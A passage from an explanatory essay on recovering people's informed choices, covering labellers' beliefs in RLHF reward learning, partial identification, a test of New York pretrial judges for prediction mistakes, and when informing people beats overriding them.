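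In the door example, she would choose A equally often under cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return, because both clips start from the same place. Only clips with different starting points can show which account she follows. Marklund and Van Roy suggest covering a version of cumulative advantage by adding another free number for each starting point. This seems to bring back the earlier problem, since those numbers could hide a false reward for reaching the door.

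There is some evidence against partial return. When Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, the reward functions they learned included rewards that the labellers only anticipated, apparently because the labellers were thinking about what would happen after the clip.

### What labellers think the robot can do

What happens after a clip also depends on how skilful the robot is. A road along a cliff may be the quickest route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that a labeller who chooses the cliff road because she overestimates the car's skill may train it to drive where it can't drive safely. In the paper's model, she scores actions by their cumulative advantage under the behaviour she expects from the car, instead of under perfect behaviour.

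Their theorem limits the damage. Suppose she misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by $\delta$, and a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now. The trained system's expected total reward then falls short by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

If she is wrong by 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss is at most 50. It could reach 50 only if the system faced that situation at every step. A more detailed version of the bound weights the error by how often the situation arises, so if it takes up 2% of the system's time (counting earlier steps more), the limit falls to 1.

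The theorem measures her error against the belief that would lead her to give the most useful answers about a fixed set of clips. It assumes that each clip is a single step, that she answers without random error, and that training produces a system consistent with all her answers. Dandekar and colleagues don't expect anyone to calculate this ideal belief in practice.

They also trained a simulated robot on a seven-by-seven grid that had a goal with a reward of 200 and two cliffs with a penalty of 200. Some fraction of the robot's moves were random, and the simulated labeller might be wrong about that fraction. The table shows the average reward after training.

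| Labeller's belief about random moves | None are random | 10% are random | 30% are random | 50% are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, though its advantage was small when 30% of the moves were random. When 10% were random, it was better for the labeller to think the robot was perfect. So the experiment supports matching labellers' beliefs to the robot's abilities only as a rule of thumb.

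To see whether beliefs affect real labellers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

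People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to give the more cautious answers. The researchers describe this as a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

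The result is suggestive, but the analysis covered only 46 people in each group. The researchers excluded 113 of the 259 participants for failing attention checks or other quality controls, then dropped eight more at random to make the groups equal. They also used only answers given with extremely high confidence. This could distort the comparison, since Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence often reflects a fear that things will turn out badly rather than confusion about the options.

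Watching the crash may have changed more than people's beliefs about the car. When asked which skills the car still needed, people who had seen it crash expressed more concern about its driving, which fits the researchers' explanation. But a frightening video could also make people care more about safety in general. Part of the change would then be in their preferences, and a learner would be mistaken to correct that part as a false belief.

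If labellers follow the bootstrapped-return account, a false belief about the car's skill needn't matter much. The future they imagine includes how the car will behave, so the error goes into $V$, and the learner can discard it. If they judge each action by its advantage, the error stays in the learned rewards. The driving study can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that people will be more cautious about a car they distrust.

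Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting labellers' beliefs about the system before they choose, by telling them about its known limits or showing them how it currently behaves. The examples shown must be representative, because a company that hid crashes could steer labellers towards whatever answers it wanted.

### When the learner is wrong

Replacing the labeller's expectation with the truth works only if the learner knows the truth. A household robot, for example, may have to guess what is behind a door from the sounds it hears. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that can't see the state of the world and estimates it with an imperfect model. They assume that people's choices reflect the correct probabilities, so the false beliefs in their analysis are the learner's.

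The proven limit on the error in the learned rewards has three parts. The first comes from having too few comparisons and is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The second comes from the learner's false beliefs about the hidden state. The third comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable, whose size depends on how wrong the beliefs might be. Collecting more comparisons doesn't directly reduce the second or third part.

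They tested this in simulations with 10 to 50,000 comparisons. The learner's probabilities were off by 0.05 to 0.30 on average. An error of 0.05 would mean, for example, putting the chance of a flood at 35% instead of 30%. The learned rewards became more accurate with more comparisons, and were generally less accurate when the learner's beliefs were worse.

The proved limit is much too loose to predict the size of the error. With the simulation's settings and a belief error of 0.05, its second and third parts add up to about 8, however many comparisons the learner has. But the simulation restricts the possible rewards so tightly that the error can't exceed about 4 on the same scale. The theorem identifies a source of error that more data may not remove, but it doesn't show that this error is large.

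Marklund and Van Roy allow the labeller to be wrong but assume the learner can see the state of the world, while Zolnouri and Cayci do the reverse. A household assistant could easily face both problems. If it relied on the same outdated flood map as the householder, it might correctly learn that she values money equally with or without a flood, and still advise her to decline flood cover.

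## Checking and using the recomputed choice

From the recomputed choice, the analyst concludes that the householder would buy the cover if she knew the odds. This conclusion depends on estimates of her belief, her tastes and the true risk, any of which could be wrong. Before using it, he should work out how large an error would reverse it.

### The 16% threshold

Given her bets, the householder would buy the cover at the true 30% only if her real belief in a flood was below 16%. More generally, if her real belief is $b$, a dollar after a flood must be worth

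$$\frac{1-b}{9b}$$

of a dollar otherwise, which falls to the break-even 7/12 when $b$ is 16%. The table shows what follows from different beliefs, all of which fit her bets equally well.

| Her real belief | Worth of a dollar after a flood | Value of buying for 200, at the true 30% | Most she would pay if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.11 | +367 | 475 |
| 10% | 1.00 | +100 | 300 |
| 15% | 0.63 | +11 | 212.5 |
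| 16% | 0.58 | 0 | 200 |
| 20% | 0.44 | −33 | 160 |
| 30% | 0.26 | −78 | 100 |

If she says 10%, the verdict holds unless her real belief is at least six points higher. If her real belief is below 10%, the case for the verdict is stronger. If she says "10 to 20%", her answer is too imprecise to determine the verdict.

The hydrologists could be wrong too. If the true chance of a flood is 25%, the threshold falls to about 13%, and if it is 35%, the threshold rises to about 19%. A stated 10% still supports buying across that range, but at the lower end it is only about three percentage points below the threshold.

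### Reporting every answer the evidence allows

When the evidence doesn't settle what someone would choose if informed, the analyst can state which beliefs or tastes he finds plausible and report every informed choice consistent with them. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data and assumptions rule out some answers but leave more than one.

Manski suggests letting people report a range of probabilities if they can't honestly give a single number. Suppose the householder says "10 to 20%". The most she would pay if informed is then between 160 and 300. The analyst can say that she would buy at 150 and decline at 320, but at 200 he has to report that she might do either.

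He can narrow the range by learning about her tastes instead of her belief. For instance, he could use Karni and Schmeidler's method and ask her to suppose that a flood and a dry year are equally likely, then ask whether she would rather have 100 dollars after a flood or 58 dollars in a dry year. If she clearly prefers the 100 dollars, a dollar after a flood is worth more to her than 7/12 of a dollar in a dry year, and the verdict is to buy.

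Sometimes the range is too wide to guide a decision. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) considers a planner who knows how well each of two treatments would work if everyone had to take it, but not how well people choose between them. Suppose treatment A would cure 60% of patients and B 30%. If no patient responds to both, 90% recover when everyone chooses correctly and none recover when everyone chooses wrongly. Free choice could therefore cure anywhere from 0 to 90%, so the planner can't tell whether it beats giving everyone A. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for researchers' practice of hiding such ranges behind convenient assumptions.

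### Testing judges for mistaken predictions

An analyst can also ask whether any plausible tastes would explain a person's choices if her beliefs were correct. If none would, either her beliefs are wrong or the analyst has left out some of her tastes.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) used this idea to test judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Under the city's system, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. But a judge might be more reluctant to detain some defendants than others, and she may learn things in the courtroom that the records omit.

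The test therefore needs a restriction on tastes. In a 2022 working version of the same article, Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact about a defendant could affect a judge's tastes, almost any pattern of decisions would be consistent with correct beliefs. Suppose that only race and age can affect her tastes, while other facts, such as previous arrests, affect only her estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court. Among defendants of the same race and age, she should release those whose risk is below some cut-off and detain those above it. If the defendants she releases from one group miss court more often than those she detains from another group would have, no cut-off can explain her decisions. What she learns in the courtroom can't explain them either, because it affects only the risk she assigns to each defendant.

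Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court. But judges receive cases more or less at random, so the decisions of lenient judges put an upper limit on how many would have. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants in a low-risk group, and 9 of the 90 miss court. At most, the other 10 would all have missed it too, for a total of 19. A stricter judge releases 60 of every 100 similar defendants, and 5 miss court. That leaves at most 14 of the 40 she detains, or 35%, who would have missed it. If 45% of the defendants she releases from a high-risk group miss court, she has ranked the two groups wrongly.

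Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. Together they heard about 243,000. An algorithm sorted the defendants into ten levels of risk. The table shows the share of judges who failed the test under each restriction, corrected for the number of tests.

| What may affect a judge's tastes | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 24% |
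| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

The conclusion that at least a fifth of these judges make systematic mistakes holds under all four restrictions. More judges fail the test when felony charges can affect their tastes, which is odd because this allows another possible explanation for their choices. This may be because Rambachan sorted defendants into risk levels separately under each restriction, so the tests in each row use slightly different comparisons.

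Where the data were informative, the judges who failed acted as though high-risk and low-risk defendants differed less than they really did. The largest errors all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

A judge could still fail the test because the restriction is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances, which the records omit. Suppose single parents are more likely to miss court, and a judge is more reluctant to detain them. She might knowingly release riskier defendants, and the test would count this as a mistake. The city's instructions make such preferences improper, but judges may still have them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, notes that decisions to jail or release people often involve more than the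 risk of reoffending.

### Changing the evidence and testing the prediction

Rambachan recommends varying the restriction on tastes and reporting how the conclusions change. An analyst who relies on selected choices can likewise vary which choices he trusts. Suppose the most the householder would pay is 300 just after a hydrologist's briefing, 260 after she passes a written test, and 210 a week later. Whichever of these choices the analyst trusts, he would conclude that she would buy at a price of 200. At 250, he would conclude that she would buy if he trusts either of the first two choices, but not if he trusts the one made a week later.

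This check is only useful if the sets of choices could be wrong for different reasons. If the briefing, the test and the later interview all used the same frightening photographs, their agreement would be weak evidence of what she would choose given accurate information alone.

A stronger check is to predict what people will choose when informed, then inform them and see. The analyst needs a *held-out* group, meaning people whose informed choices he didn't use to build his account. The procedure has four steps:

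1. Measure everyone's beliefs and choices, and set some people aside at random.
2. Write down what each person in that group should choose once informed.
3. Tell a random half of the group the true odds, and check that they believe them.
4. Compare their choices with the predictions, and with the choices of the half who weren't told.

The analyst should check individual predictions as well as the total. Suppose he predicts that 60 of 100 informed householders will buy insurance cover, and 60 do. If the buyers include 36 of the 60 he expected to buy and 24 of the 40 he expected to decline, the total is right, but his predictions don't help identify who wants the cover, because 60% of each group bought it.

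This test can also distinguish the two explanations for the householder's refusal, because only people who had underestimated the risk should start buying once they accept the 30% figure. Miller and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they told women in Mozambique the average risk of pregnancy, though they compared predicted use of contraception with stated intentions.

If the prediction fails, the analyst still has to find out why. People may not have believed the figure, he may have misjudged their tastes, or the information may have changed those tastes. If the prediction succeeds, he has good reason to use the method for similar people he can't inform.

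### Informing, asking again or overriding

The analyst can use the recomputed choice by telling the householder the odds and letting her choose, by asking her again after showing her what her answers imply, or by buying the cover on her behalf.

The analyst needs the least confidence in the verdict if he only tells her the odds. She can then buy the cover if she had underestimated the risk, or still decline it if she had good reason to. Asking her again helps when she knows the odds but may not have used them. The analyst could explain that, given her bets and her stated belief of 10%, she should want the cover at 30%. If she still declines, he may have misjudged her tastes. But if he keeps asking until she agrees, he learns little from her final answer.

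Overriding her choice requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the analyst can't tell whether she believes the risk is 10% and values money equally whether or not the insured event happens, or already believes the risk is 30%. Buying the cover for her gains her 100 in the first case and loses her 78 in the second, so it beats doing nothing if he thinks the first case is more than 44% likely. But he should compare buying the cover with telling her the odds. If this always corrected a false belief, it would gain her the same 100 in the first case and lose her nothing in the second.

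Overriding her choice can be better than informing her only if information often fails to correct her mistake. If informing her would work half the time, the analyst should be more than 61% sure that she is mistaken before he overrides her, and if it would work nine times in ten, more than 89% sure. These thresholds would be higher still if they included any objection she has to someone else deciding for her.

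Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, discusses a similar view in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let a passer-by seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would have the passer-by warn him and let him decide. The householder also faces only a risk, and there is usually time to explain it before her policy comes up for renewal.

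The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raise a more general objection to overriding people. *Repudiated Preferences* (Barnes, 2024) explains that they ask what a policymaker would have to know to have a reasonable chance of improving on people's own decisions, and that they put people's true preferences high on the list. They were responding to Sunstein, who had argued that policymakers could learn from the choices of informed and unbiased people.

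Their objection is strong against overriding the householder's choice, because an official who buys flood insurance for her needs to know how much she values money after a flood. It is weaker against informing her, because the official then needs to know only the odds and how to explain them. Sunstein's proposal partly answers the objection where informed choosers exist and share her tastes, but the official has to show that both conditions hold.

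Barnes adds that knowing what would be best for someone doesn't settle what a policy may do. Suppose a school steers a boy who likes electronics towards university, when he would otherwise have trained as an electrician. Barnes argues that the school has interfered with his ability to plan his own life even if he is later glad of it, so accurately predicting that he will be glad doesn't answer the objection.

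### When a mandate beats free choice

A government can't always ask each person, so it may have to choose between one rule for everyone and leaving people to decide. Manski and Sheshinski point out that false beliefs are not enough to justify a rule, because they do harm only when they change what people choose. One American guideline recommends routine screening for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is below 1.7%, and more intensive care above that. If that threshold suits the patient, a doctor who thinks a 0.5% risk is 1.5% will still choose correctly, but one who thinks a 1.6% risk is 1.8% will not, even though the second error is only a fifth as large.

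Free choice also lets people use information that the government lacks. Suppose 100 homes look alike to an official, but 60 have a 30% chance of flooding and 40 have a 10% chance. All the owners value money equally whether or not their home floods, so each high-risk owner gains 100 from buying cover and each low-risk owner loses 100. Compulsory cover produces a total gain of 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000. If every owner knew their own risk and chose freely, the total gain would be 6,000.

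If only a share $q$ of each group chooses correctly, free choice produces

$$6{,}000\,q - 4{,}000\,(1-q),$$

which is less than 2,000 when $q$ is below 60%. If 90 of the homes were high-risk, compulsory cover would be better unless more than 90% of owners chose correctly. A mandate therefore does best when people would benefit from the same option and often fail to choose it.

To make this comparison, the official needs to know how many people would benefit, by how much, and how often each group makes mistakes. Manski and Sheshinski think planners rarely know this. They don't think the evidence settles the case for binding guidelines even in medicine, where statistical formulas have consistently predicted outcomes better than clinicians. Most of the studies compare yes-or-no predictions, not probabilities, and they don't account for how much patients value each outcome.

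Their pessimism may be too strong for simple decisions. They accept that a planner needs only enough knowledge to tell which policy is better. If the official could show that between 20% and 40% of owners in each group choose correctly, compulsory cover would be better than leaving owners alone. He would still have to compare it with informing them.

A planner can also limit intervention to the decisions where there is evidence of a mistake. Rambachan estimated the effect of letting an algorithm replace the judges who had failed his test. Replacing them only for the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants did at least as well as leaving all the decisions to them, however much weight he gave to needless detention. It improved the worst outcome consistent with the data by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants made that outcome up to 25% worse under some weightings. The judges may have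 had useful information about the other defendants that the algorithm lacked.

### What people do when they can intervene

Someone who can override a choice may not use that power to give the chooser what he would want if informed. Grossmann tested this with students who could either let another person choose between a sure payment and a lottery, or impose one of the two on them. The result did not affect the students' own earnings.

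In an experiment with 600 students, most let the chooser decide even when he knew nothing about the lottery's odds. In that case 22% intervened, compared with about 8% when he knew the odds exactly. In an earlier experiment with 300 students, participants also intervened less as the chooser saw more sample draws from the lottery.

The few who intervened often followed their own tastes. When they didn't know what the chooser would want if informed, those who preferred the sure payment themselves were 26 percentage points more likely to impose it. Grossmann then told students which option an uninformed chooser would have picked with full information. Learning that he would have picked the sure payment made interveners about 25 points more likely to impose it. Preferring it themselves added about 13 points, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from 25.

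Interveners also favoured the safe option. When both they and the chooser preferred the sure payment, they imposed it 80% of the time. When both preferred the lottery, they imposed it only 52% of the time, so nearly half of these interventions gave the chooser something neither of them wanted.

In another part of the experiment, students decided whether to tell the chooser the odds. Those who kept him uninformed were also more likely to intervene, and about 3% of students seemed to withhold the information strategically. This is a reason for someone other than the person who wants to intervene to check whether the chooser could be told the odds instead. The check matters especially for flood insurance, because buying cover is the safe option and an official may be inclined to impose it whatever the householder's informed preference is.
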